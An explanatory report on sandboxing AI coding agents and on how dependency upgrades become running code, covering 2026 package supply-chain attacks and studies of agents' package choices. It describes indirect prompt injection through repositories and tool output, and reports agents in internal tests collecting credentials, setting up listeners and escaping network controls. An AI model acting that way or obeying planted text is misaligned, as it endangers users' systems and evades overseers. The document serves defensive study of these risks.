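# Sandboxing AI-generated code and dependency upgrades at each execution

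## What runs when an AI agent runs code

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. A person describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, and runs commands to check whether the edits worked. Much of what it runs is code that nobody has read. The model wrote some of it seconds earlier, and much of the rest comes from packages, which are software that other people publish for reuse. The packages a project relies on are its dependencies, and upgrading one means downloading and running new code.

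A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and computing resources a running program can use. A per-execution sandbox lasts for only one run or task. The code inside may still be wrong or hostile, but the damage should stay within limits that someone chose in advance.

### From a request to a running program

Suppose a developer types "fix this failing test" into a coding agent, where a test is a short program that checks whether other code does what it should. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run anything itself. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions on the host, which is the developer's machine and its operating system.

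*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the developer's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a closing message for the user or a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. In this example, the first tool call would probably name the shell tool, which runs typed commands, and contain the command that starts the project's tests. The harness runs that command, adds its output to the conversation and queries the model again. The model's input now includes the error message, so the next tool call may open the faulty file, another may change a line, and a later one runs the tests again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

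According to Bolin, a single request can set off hundreds of these calls. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents' code on Linux, reports dozens of commands a minute for one task, including package installations, test runs, downloads and newly generated snippets. At that pace, a person could approve each command but would hardly have time to read it.

Each command becomes a process, which is a running program together with the memory it occupies. A process cannot access the disk or the network directly, because the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory, processes and devices. To open a file, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel first checks whether the process has permission. A program that made no system calls could change nothing outside its own memory, so many sandboxes work by restricting what system calls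 can do.

Suppose the test fails because one of the project's packages is out of date. The project's manifest is a file that lists the packages it needs and the versions it will accept. A package manager reads this file, downloads the packages from a registry (a server, usually public, that stores published packages) and installs them. It also writes a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package it installed, including those that other packages needed. The lockfile usually includes a checksum for each package, a short fingerprint that shows whether the contents have changed. To upgrade the outdated package, the model outputs another command, and the harness runs it like any other. Some packages contain install scripts, which the package manager runs during installation, so outside code may run before the test runs again.

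### Whose permissions the code has

By default, all these processes have the permissions of the person who started the agent. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* identifies the root of the exposure as agents running command-line tools with the same permissions and entitlements as the user. An ordinary operating system grants access by account and has no separate category for code that a model wrote or that came in a third-party package. A test run can therefore open any file the developer can. On a working machine, that includes the source code of other projects and the developer's SSH keys, which let whoever holds them log in to other computers.

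Many harnesses try to inspect each command before running it. But a command to run the tests launches a test program, which loads the project, which loads its packages, and any of these can launch further processes. According to NVIDIA, the harness cannot monitor what happens once control passes to such a subprocess. Limits set by the operating system still apply there. In Codex, according to OpenAI, the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every process descended from that command inherits them.

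That covers what goes through the shell tool, but an agent does more than run shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the sandbox for shell commands is off by default, and the agent's own file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers (add-on programs that supply the model with extra tools) work outside it. Bolin describes a similar division in Codex, whose sandbox applies to its own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers must provide their own protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that sandboxing is effective only if every relevant effect passes through it. A description of an agent as sandboxed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which actions the sandbox covers.

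### Four sources of harm

The most obvious source of harm is a mistake by the model. For example, it might try to clear a temporary folder before rerunning a test, get the path wrong, and delete a week of work. Willison (2026) notes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that an agent's mistakes may damage or compromise anything it can read or edit, and that smaller and cheaper models make more mistakes.

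Prompt injection is text written to make a model that reads it follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. NVIDIA's security testers consider indirect prompt injection, where the text is in content the agent reads while working, the main threat to coding agents. They list repositories, proposed code changes, project histories, instruction files for agents, and responses from MCP servers as sources. An agent fixing a test routinely reads several of these.

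A package can do harm even when the model makes no error. Its publisher may have made it malicious, or it may contain an unintentional flaw that an attacker later exploits. *Sandlock* counts package scripts, along with downloaded files and generated commands, as code that an attacker may influence. Model error and malicious packages can also combine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) mentions malware that gets in through hallucinated package names, when the model invents a plausible name and the package published under that name is malicious.

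Last, a model may pursue something its user did not ask for. The evidence for this is more recent and harder to weigh. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building agents, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both documented attempts to escape from sandboxes during internal tests in mid-2026. Agents collected credentials, tried to set up lasting network listeners, and deployed packages with disguised contents. According to the handbook, none of these attempts succeeded against "properly hardened environments". That claim is hard to test, because any environment an agent escapes can be judged afterward not to have been properly hardened. Prasakis cites a case in which OpenAI's agents did escape, getting past the controls on their network access and breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He calls the break-in inadvertent. Neither account shows how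 often anything similar happens in ordinary work, outside of tests.

One sandbox can protect against all four because it acts on what the code does. A process might try to read the developer's SSH keys and send them to an unfamiliar server because the model misunderstood the task, obeyed a planted comment, or sought access it was never given, or because a package acted alone. The system calls are the same in every case, so a rule that blocks them works even when nobody can tell the cause at the time, as often happens. Prasakis therefore treats the agent itself as the adversary, assumes it fully controls everything inside the sandbox, and calls the reason it turned hostile "immaterial".

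Willison contrasts sandboxes with the modes that Claude Code and Codex both offer, in which further AI checks decide whether an action is safe enough to proceed. He thinks these modes appear to work well, but unlike a sandbox, they depend on a model judging each action correctly.

The cause still affects how strong the sandbox has to be. A mistaken command that hits a limit usually only produces an error message, but an attacker, or a model pursuing a goal, may look for a way around the limit. The handbook concludes from the 2026 tests that designers should assume active, goal-directed escape attempts as well as accidents. A sandbox that works well against accidental file deletion may be inadequate against a hostile package, even though it enforces the same rule.

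### Two boundaries

Prasakis built SideKernel, a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. It runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Prasakis separates two boundaries to explain what such a sandbox should protect.

The south boundary covers all communication between the sandbox and the host. It is meant to protect the host, for instance from code that installs malware or deletes valuable files. Prasakis treats the threat as running only from the sandbox to the host.

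The north boundary governs traffic between the sandbox and every other machine, whether on the internet or on the office network. Code in the sandbox may send out data that the user has made available there, or attack other people's systems from it. Hostile material can also come in, such as a malicious package from a registry. Running the developer's failing test may not require any traffic across this boundary, but upgrading a package to fix the test normally does.

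The two boundaries leave the project folder exposed, and it is probably what the developer cares about most. The south boundary protects the host's running system and the files that the user has not shared. The project folder is shared because the agent needs it to do useful work, and Prasakis lists among the accepted risks that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything there. Keeping a copy of the project elsewhere helps with that risk.

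Whether the harness runs inside the sandbox also matters. SideKernel puts the whole agent inside. For their own tools, Willison and his colleagues run the agent on the user's machine and send only its commands to the sandbox. In their view, an agent inside its own sandbox can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, whereas a separate sandbox has a clearer boundary that is easier to audit. *Sandlock* treats the agent's own software as trusted, which is compatible with this design. The harness does need to be trustworthy, because on the host it still has the user's permissions, as does any tool it runs outside the sandbox.

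### How long a sandbox lasts

"Per execution" can mean per command or per task. The task is often the more practical unit because its steps depend on each other. For example, a later command may need a package that an earlier one installed. *TideSand* (2026), a paper on running many agent sandboxes together, gives this dependence as a reason a sandbox may keep its files, processes and memory from the first step of a task to the last. Such a sandbox is still per-execution because it ends with the task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around models, describes cloud agents that give each task its own sandbox, with a separate snapshot of the files, so that one run cannot contaminate another. GitLab, which hosts software projects, also runs its agents in a new sandbox each time.

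Starting a new process for each command does not reset the file system. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that one agent, mini-swe-agent, runs each command in a separate subshell without a container. If one command deletes a file, the file is still gone when the next command starts.

A session-long sandbox stays up through a conversation that may include several tasks. In Cloudflare's developer guide *Sandbox*, every turn sent to the same agent reaches the same sandbox, and the example code keeps it for ten minutes after the agent goes idle. A persistent sandbox has no natural end. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes one that a program calls up by name and that sleeps when idle and wakes on the next request. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable skills for agents, treats the choice as an open design question and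 adds the option of varying the sandboxing with how far the operator trusts the code.

The longer a sandbox lasts, the more collects in it. If a developer uses the same sandbox all week, a malicious package installed on Monday is still there on Thursday, when the developer brings in a password for an unrelated task. NVIDIA recommends managing the life of a sandbox so that code, secrets and intellectual property do not build up. Destroying a sandbox removes what was inside, but it cannot recall data that has already left or undo changes to a shared folder. A new sandbox also contains whatever is in the image, the stored copy of a system, from which it starts. SideKernel creates a new microVM at every launch, but a user can save installed packages into a personal image that later sandboxes reuse. A malicious package saved that way would be in every sandbox started from that image.

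### What there is to protect

A sandbox can protect the secrecy of data, the integrity of files and the availability of the machine.

A sandbox can keep data secret by stopping code from reading it or from sending it anywhere. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains why the standard settings rely mostly on blocking sending. Compilers and other build tools need files from all over the machine, so restricting reads to the project would break ordinary work. Codex therefore cuts off the network but lets commands read most of what the user can read, possibly including configuration files that contain keys.

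Integrity depends on limiting where code can write. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block writes outside the project, partly because some files elsewhere on the machine later run automatically outside the sandbox. A weaker measure is to save the state of the project's files after each tool call, as Cline, another agent in the source-code study, does. This helps a developer undo damage but doesn't prevent it.

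Availability means that the machine keeps working. A test that loops forever by accident can threaten it, and the usual remedies are quotas on memory and processor time, or a timeout. Cloudflare's example stops a command, and every process it started, after sixty seconds. Protection can be partial. *Sandlock*, for example, explicitly excludes deliberate exhaustion of kernel-wide shared resources from its threat model.

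Keys are especially hard to keep secret during a dependency upgrade. OpenAI points out that the package manager cannot download anything with the network off, so the user has to grant additional access. Newly downloaded code may then be running on a machine where the keys are readable and at least one network route out is open.

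## How a dependency upgrade becomes running code

An upgrade usually takes one command, and the visible change may be a single line in the manifest, but that line can bring in code from several publishers. Some of this code runs within seconds on the machine where the agent is working, and some runs days later on a server that holds customer data. A sandbox only helps if it is in place when the harmful code runs.

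### One changed line

In a hypothetical project, the manifest lists only one package, webclient, which needs parser, retry and cookies. These three are transitive dependencies, packages that a project uses only because another package needs them.

The developer's agent changes the version of webclient in the manifest from ^2.3.0 to ^3.0.0. In npm, the main package manager and registry for JavaScript, the caret allows any later version as long as the first non-zero number stays the same, so ^3.0.0 accepts 3.0.1 and 3.9.0 but not 4.0.0. An exact pin, written 3.0.0, accepts only that version. The package manager then resolves the versions by looking up which releases exist, normally taking the newest that fits, and repeating this for everything webclient 3 needs. Then it updates the lockfile.

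| Package | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| webclient | 2.3.0 | 3.1.2 | The new line in the manifest |
| parser | 1.4.1 | 2.0.3 | Webclient 3 needs version 2 |
| retry | 1.0.5 | 1.1.4 | Webclient 3 needs 1.1.0 or later |
| cookies | 0.9.2 | none | Webclient 3 doesn't need it |
| compress | none | 4.2.0 | Webclient 3 needs it |
| bits | none | 1.0.8 | Compress needs it |

A one-line change to the manifest has changed six entries in the lockfile, two of them for packages that are new to the project. A reviewer who reads only the manifest won't see the package name `bits`.

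In March 2026, an attacker exploited that blind spot by publishing malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests. According to Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm*, version 1.14.1 differed from the clean release by one added line, which declared a dependency on the package plain-crypto-js. The axios code never used that package. Many projects didn't have to request the upgrade to get it. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* explains that the version ranges ^1.14.0 and ^0.30.0 both allowed a malicious version at the next install. A lockfile would normally have kept a project on its recorded version until someone asked for an update.

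The checksums in the lockfile guard against a different problem, a release file that changes after its checksum is recorded. If the package manager downloads bits 1.0.8 again next month and the file has changed, the checksum no longer matches and the installation stops. In its *Incident Report* (2026) on two attacks, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python, does not regard a list of versions without checksums as a lockfile. This rules out the output of pip freeze, a common command for recording versions. But a checksum can't show that the first download was safe. Every upgrade records new checksums, and if the release was already malicious, later installs will reproduce it exactly.

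### Resolution, download and installation

During version resolution, nearly all the code that runs belongs to the package manager. It runs with the user's permissions and may have a token for a private registry, which works like a password. Python is an exception because some of its packages come only as source code, and the package manager may have to run part of their build code to determine their dependencies.

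The download only writes files to disk. For most packages, this is the last chance to inspect the release before any of it runs.

Install scripts run next, also with the user's permissions. Each package's publisher writes them, often for a good reason such as compiling a component for the user's machine. On the developer's laptop, an install script in the bits package could read the SSH keys, any passwords stored in environment variables (settings that a process passes on to the processes it starts), and the token that lets the developer publish packages. Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, says malicious packages most commonly attack through the postinstall script, which npm runs after installing a package.

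The axios attack used an install script, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* confirms that the code ran during installation. United Nations University warns that anyone who later inspects the installed copy of plain-crypto-js will see a clean manifest with no install script.

A malicious release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a cloud platform that runs AI-generated code in sandboxes, appeared in October 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes how the install script ran directly on developers' machines and build servers. Tensorlake's sandboxes were not breached, but they gave no protection because developers install the package, which controls the sandboxes, outside them.

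Python's ready-made packages, called wheels, have no install scripts, but they can contain startup files that Python runs every time it starts. Attackers put one in version 1.82.8 of litellm, a package that programs use to call many AI companies' models. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was enough to run the malicious code, whereas the code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported the affected part of the package. PyPI describes the malware as running on install, but strictly, the startup file ran when the next Python process started. On a developer's machine that is usually soon, and the process could belong to an unrelated project.

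### From the build to production

A build turns the project's source code into the form that people run. Build tools are usually dependencies too, so an upgrade can replace the program that produces the release. On a laptop, a malicious build tool can reach whatever an install script can. Most teams also build on a server that automatically checks and packages every change. This server has fewer personal files but often holds more valuable secrets, such as the tokens for publishing the project's own packages.

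Malicious code in a dependency upgrade may be able to obtain new credentials as well as steal stored ones. In November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code copied stored secrets and also requested new tokens from cloud services, although nobody has confirmed that the services issued any. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told the outlet that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". Replacing the stolen secrets would therefore not be enough.

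A package's code can next run when a program imports it, because importing runs the package's main file before the program calls any of its functions. In May 2026, three malicious versions of the npm package node-ipc had no install script. According to The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026), the attacker had appended the malicious code to the main file, so it ran at every import, and turning off install scripts would not have stopped it. One of the versions stayed inactive unless the location of the program's main file matched a value the attacker had computed beforehand. It was evidently meant for one particular project or developer, and anyone else who tested it would not have seen the malicious code run.

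Tests import and run the project and its packages, sometimes with working passwords for a database or a paid service. They check for wrong results, so a package that steals keys while still doing its normal job can pass them. Both malicious versions of agent-framework relied on Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit worked as usual. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that malware in a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites, accidentally broke tests during publishing. TanStack acknowledged that the attack might otherwise have gone unnoticed for far longer.

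Some malware also delays part of its attack. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages that began stealing data immediately but waited 48 to 96 hours to start a second, more thorough stage. They skipped the delay on build servers, presumably because those machines may not exist two days later.

When a colleague approves the upgrade, the developer merges it into the project's main version. Merging doesn't itself run package code, but it usually starts another build, with fuller permissions than the build for the proposed change. Everyone who fetches the main version afterward will install the new packages on their own machine. GitHub, which hosts software projects, also has a trigger called pull_request_target that can start a project's automated jobs with the main project's permissions before any merge, as soon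 as an outsider proposes a change. PyPI advises against using this trigger, and TanStack traced its compromise to a chain of weaknesses that included it.

Deployment puts the program on the servers where people use it. Webclient and its dependencies then run for weeks with the service's permissions, which may cover customer data and production databases. Deployment can also install the dependencies again, for example when a team builds an image that contains the program and everything it needs. If this installation resolves the versions again, production may get different code from what passed the tests. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists anyone who built an image with an unpinned litellm on the day of the attack as possibly affected. Users of LiteLLM's official image were not affected because it pins its dependencies.

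### What an approval covers

Suppose the colleague carefully reviews webclient 3.1.2 and all its dependencies on Monday. The project has no lockfile, so the colleague has in effect approved the range ^3.0.0. On Wednesday, webclient's publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, releases 3.1.3. Thursday's deployment installs it, and the service runs code that did not exist on Monday.

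PyPI estimates from download counts that 40 to 50 percent of litellm installs had no pinned version and took the newest release. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in 152 minutes, or about 780 times a minute, while litellm normally gets around 1,700 installs a minute. The estimate assumes ordinary traffic that day, and users of one AI package may not be typical.

Pinning webclient to an exact version would still let parser and retry change, because webclient declares its own version ranges for them. LiteLLM warned projects that had never named litellm but received it through another package, such as an agent framework. A lockfile also fixes the versions of these indirect dependencies, provided that the install command follows it. Some commands rewrite the lockfile if it doesn't match the manifest. Nesbitt wants agents to install exactly what the lockfile contains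 and to submit any change to it for review.

Some references look exact, but what they point to can change. Automated jobs on GitHub often identify the outside components they use by a tag such as v4, which the component's owner can later attach to different code. PyPI recommends using the commit identifier instead, a long string computed from the contents, which cannot point to anything else. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus found in *YUL* (2026) that coding agents also tend to use tags.

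The reviewer may also have read the wrong files, because people tend to review a package's source in its public repository, while the package manager downloads a finished file from the registry. Nothing forces the two to match. Phoenix Security found no commit or tag in the axios repository that corresponded to version 1.14.1. LiteLLM's repository stayed clean in March, and people who installed from the repository were safe.

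Provenance, a signed record that links a published file to its source and build process, is supposed to close this gap. Earlier axios releases had provenance and the malicious one did not, so a check for it would have raised an alarm. The same check would have passed the malicious TanStack releases. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), the attackers took over the project's real release process, which gave their packages valid provenance. Similarly, LiteLLM (2026) reports that its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, writes that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.

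A lockfile doesn't control what a package downloads once it is running. The axios malware downloaded its main program from the attacker's server. The Tensorlake malware could look up its server's address in a smart contract, a program stored on a public blockchain, so its operators could redirect it without publishing a new version. A package can therefore behave differently from one run to the next even if its checksum hasn't changed. This is a reason to sandbox every run, including runs of code that someone has reviewed and approved.

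### Old flaws and honest mistakes

Avoiding upgrades isn't safe either. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once it had verified one. It later disclosed a flaw that could let outsiders reach protected management functions without logging in, and it recommends version 1.84.0 or later to fix the flaw. A team that stayed on 1.82.6 would have missed the fix.

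An attacker has to get code into a package to create a malicious release, but an old release already contains the flaw, often publicly described, so the attacker only has to find someone who still runs it. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security issues as up-to-date ones. Teams that neglect upgrades may neglect other things too, so the old packages probably don't account for the whole difference.

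A new release can also break a program without containing malicious code or known flaws. In July 2026, LiteLLM 1.91.0 disrupted prompt caching, which reuses text a model has already processed, for teams running Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service. Every request still returned a correct answer, so only the bill and the caching statistics showed that anything was wrong. The teams that reported the problem saw their daily spending double or triple.

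Version 1.100.0 failed more severely, but only in the unusual case where a model provider kept failing while a supporting database was also unreachable. A one-line change made the record of failed requests roughly double in size with each retry. One customer had both problems at once in September, and a single process grew to 61 gigabytes of memory before the service went down. LiteLLM had merged a fix for the growth two days before it released 1.100.0, but the release didn't include it.

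A sandbox can limit what an attacker gains through a malicious release or an old flaw, but it can't make a faulty release work. Neither of LiteLLM's faults would have needed access that a sandbox should block. Waiting a few days before upgrading gives others time to discover malware or a bug, but it prolongs exposure to any flaw that the new release fixes.

### How long malicious releases stay available

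Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, and reaches users only if they install it by mistake. The 2026 attacks that drew the most attention instead put malware into packages that people already used. The times for litellm come from PyPI's account. Those for axios come from its lead maintainer's timeline, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, and the download figure comes from Datadog Security Labs. The timing of the agent-framework attack comes from TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

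| Package | Date in 2026 | Time from publication | Scale | When the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| litellm | March 24 | 2 h 32 min to quarantine | Over 119,000 malicious downloads | On import, or at the next start of Python |
| axios | March 31 | 2 h 54 min to removal | Over 100 million weekly downloads of all versions | During installation |
| TanStack | May | About 20 min to detection | 84 versions of 42 packages | During installation |
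| Tensorlake | October 8 | About 11 min to detection | About 12,000 weekly downloads of all versions | During installation |
| agent-framework | November 17 | 31 min to quarantine, then about 8 min for a second version | Perhaps 150 malicious downloads | At the next start of Python |

LiteLLM's maintainers give a much shorter time for their own case, about 40 minutes. Given PyPI's download count, that would mean nearly 3,000 malicious downloads a minute, well above the usual rate for all versions of litellm together, so PyPI's longer time is more plausible. LiteLLM itself tells users to check anything they installed over a period of more than five hours.

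LiteLLM believes that attackers obtained its publishing credentials through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that it ran as part of its release process. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines, and attackers use those tokens to compromise the next package. The Shai-Hulud worm, which first appeared on npm in 2025, automates this cycle by republishing its victims' packages with itself inside. *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a related attack in May 2026, in which researchers counted 637 malicious versions of 317 packages within 22 minutes.

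With axios, the attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer. They posed as a company founder and invited him to a convincing online workspace, then to a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. The update he installed gave them control of his computer. According to StepSecurity, they had also published a clean version of plain-crypto-js about 18 hours ahead, so that scanners would not flag it as a brand-new package. Outsiders noticed the attack roughly 40 minutes after the first malicious release and reported it on the project's page, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another contributor then contacted npm directly.

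The later cases in the table ended sooner, but five attacks are too few to establish a trend, and security companies watch popular packages closely. Removing a release also doesn't stop the attacker from publishing another. The second malicious version of agent-framework appeared two minutes after PyPI had quarantined the first, and the security firms that analyzed it could not explain how the attacker had gained permission to publish.

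Malicious packages can do harm even in a short period. The February malware stole cryptocurrency keys within seconds of installation, and removing a package from a registry does not recover what it stole. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) estimated in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious LiteLLM releases may have affected more than 2,500 organizations.

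Less popular packages can escape notice for much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. Together they were downloaded 40,000 times, about a third as many as litellm's malicious versions in two and a half hours. The low download count may help explain why the campaign lasted so long.

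## How agents choose, install and approve dependencies

When an agent adds or upgrades a package, the model's output determines the package's name, its version and sometimes the registry it comes from. A person may not see these choices until they review the pull request, a proposed change to the project's main version. By then the agent has often installed and run the package. Researchers have measured how well agents choose versions and how often they follow unsafe installation instructions, but hardly anyone has measured how well AI systems decide whether to approve upgrades.

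### Versions with known vulnerabilities

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), Singla, Çakar and colleagues at Purdue University studied 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. For every package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether that version had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request opened.

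| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of these that need a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixes minus introductions | –98 | +1,316 |

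Neither agents nor people chose a vulnerable version often, and both could usually have avoided it by picking another release. The agents' vulnerable choices were harder to repair because more than a third of them needed a new major version, a change in the first number that usually signals existing code may break. But the vulnerabilities people introduced were more often critical, at 23.3 percent compared with 12.0 percent for agents.

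Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and the people were doing the same tasks, so they present the human figures only as context. Their data suggest that the tasks differed, since the average human pull request changed nearly ten dependencies and the average agent pull request fewer than two. A person replacing a project's old packages will fix many vulnerabilities, while an agent adding a button to a web page will probably fix none. About four fifths of the gap between –98 and +1,316 comes from the number of fixes, so the gap may be due more to the work people gave to agents than to the agents' judgment. The comparison of 2.46 with 1.64 percent depends less on how many upgrades each group made, but the type of project could still affect it.

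Additions made up 45 percent of the agents' changes, or roughly 24,000 packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3 percent of agents' pull requests add a new library. These findings are compatible because the first is a share of changes and the second is a share of pull requests, and a pull request that creates a new project can add dozens of packages at once. Most pull requests from agents may therefore need no check for new packages, while a few need a long one.

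A package version with a known vulnerability usually still works, so ordinary tests rarely catch it. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would also score whether an agent reuses packages the project already has and avoids vulnerable versions. It would give the agent each task twice, once with the project's dependency rules and once without, to measure how well it follows rules separately from how well it chooses unprompted.

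### Versions from memory

One likely cause of bad choices is that a model recalls version numbers from its training data, which ends before anyone uses the model. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this leads to outdated packages. They wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems (package registries and their tools). Each task asked for a feature that a popular package provides, such as heavy numerical computation in Python, without naming any package.

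Two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenCode (running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), each did every task three times. A run counted as stale if the version the agent declared excluded the newest stable release. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never declared the package.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
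| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All six | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| Without GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

Much of the overall rates of 29 and 39 percent comes from GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. It has no command that looks up the newest release of a component, so both agents typed a version from memory. For example, they wrote v4 for a common component that had reached v7.0.1. Someone who uses an agent mainly for Python or JavaScript should expect far fewer stale versions, although the zero rate for npm comes from very few runs.

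In the other ecosystems, the result depended mostly on whether the agent looked the version up. The package tools for Go, Rust, JavaScript and Python have commands that find the newest release and record it, and both agents usually ran them. With Maven, Opus checked the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14. In one run, DeepSeek found the latest release of a database connector but still declared an older one "for predictability".

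A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable and is sometimes the right choice. Both agents stayed on an old release of a Go package because later ones needed a newer version of Go than the machine had.

### Checking the manifest before it reaches the disk

YUL, a tool that Sharma and colleagues built, runs as a hook in the harness and corrects stale versions while the agent is working. When the agent tries to save a manifest, the harness first passes the proposed text to YUL, which extracts every dependency and queries the registry for its latest release. If the agent writes webclient 2.3.0 when the latest release is 3.1.2, YUL blocks the write and returns a message that names 3.1.2. The model then produces a new manifest, which YUL also checks, and the manifest is saved to disk only if it passes.

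YUL also blocks packages missing from the registry and version ranges that exclude the latest release. It applies the same test to install commands that specify a version. A command without a version passes because it fetches the newest release.

With YUL installed, 39 of 42 stale Opus runs (93 percent) and 52 of 54 stale DeepSeek runs (96 percent) ended on the latest release. Two of the three Opus failures came from a part of the Rust manifest that YUL couldn't read, and in the third, Opus kept an old release for compatibility. In both DeepSeek failures, the model rejected YUL's message as a possible prompt injection. DeepSeek flagged the message this way in 11 runs altogether, often because the suggested release was newer than its training data.

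DeepSeek had some reason to be cautious. OpenCode presented YUL's message as an error from the file-writing tool, and a real attack might also take the form of an unexplained instruction to install a particular version. Opus never expressed the same doubt. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook, and its standing instructions tell the model to treat them as coming from the user.

Sharma and colleagues overstate YUL, even on their own results, when they describe it as a guarantee against stale dependencies. YUL checks what a manifest declares, so a lockfile can still hold the project to an older release that the declared range allows. The newest release may also be the dangerous one. *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* announces a three-day wait for Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing upgrades automatically, and YUL's rule conflicts with that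 wait.

### Unsafe setup instructions

An agent can also install the wrong package because a project's own files point to it. For *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) built small, working Python projects in which an ordinary file, such as the setup guide or the manifest, led to something unsafe. They asked each agent to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the project worked, without mentioning security.

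The study used twelve scenarios to test nine configurations, each of which paired a harness with a model. Claude Code ran with three Claude models, GitHub's Copilot CLI with two of the same models, and OpenAI's Codex CLI with three GPT models. The ninth configuration was Cursor, which selected its model automatically. Each scenario ran 10 or 30 times per configuration.

An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything unsafe. An agent that installed a package and then warned about it failed, since a malicious package could already have run. The researchers applied fixed rules to the record of packages, versions and sources present after the run, and to any warning in the transcript. When the installation record and the transcript conflicted, another model classified the run and the researchers confirmed its label, but the model couldn't overrule the installation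 record.

The table gives the main results. The untrusted registry scenario has two rows because Bagmar and Saraf ran it with two kinds of address.

| Problem in the project | Configurations that caught it in at least 90% of runs | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 9 of 9 | 29 of 30 |
| Plausible alternative spelling | 5 of 9 | 2 of 30 |
| 377 misspelled names in one file | 3 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
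| Extra registry with a fake newer version of a public package | 5 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 1 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted registry on the internet | 3 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Registry address inside the dependency list | 1 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Configuration file that redirects downloads | 3 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 9 | 0 of 30 |
| Error message that recommends a package | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |

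Agents caught bad package names much more reliably than bad package sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages, whereas companies often use additional registries for legitimate reasons. They didn't test this explanation.

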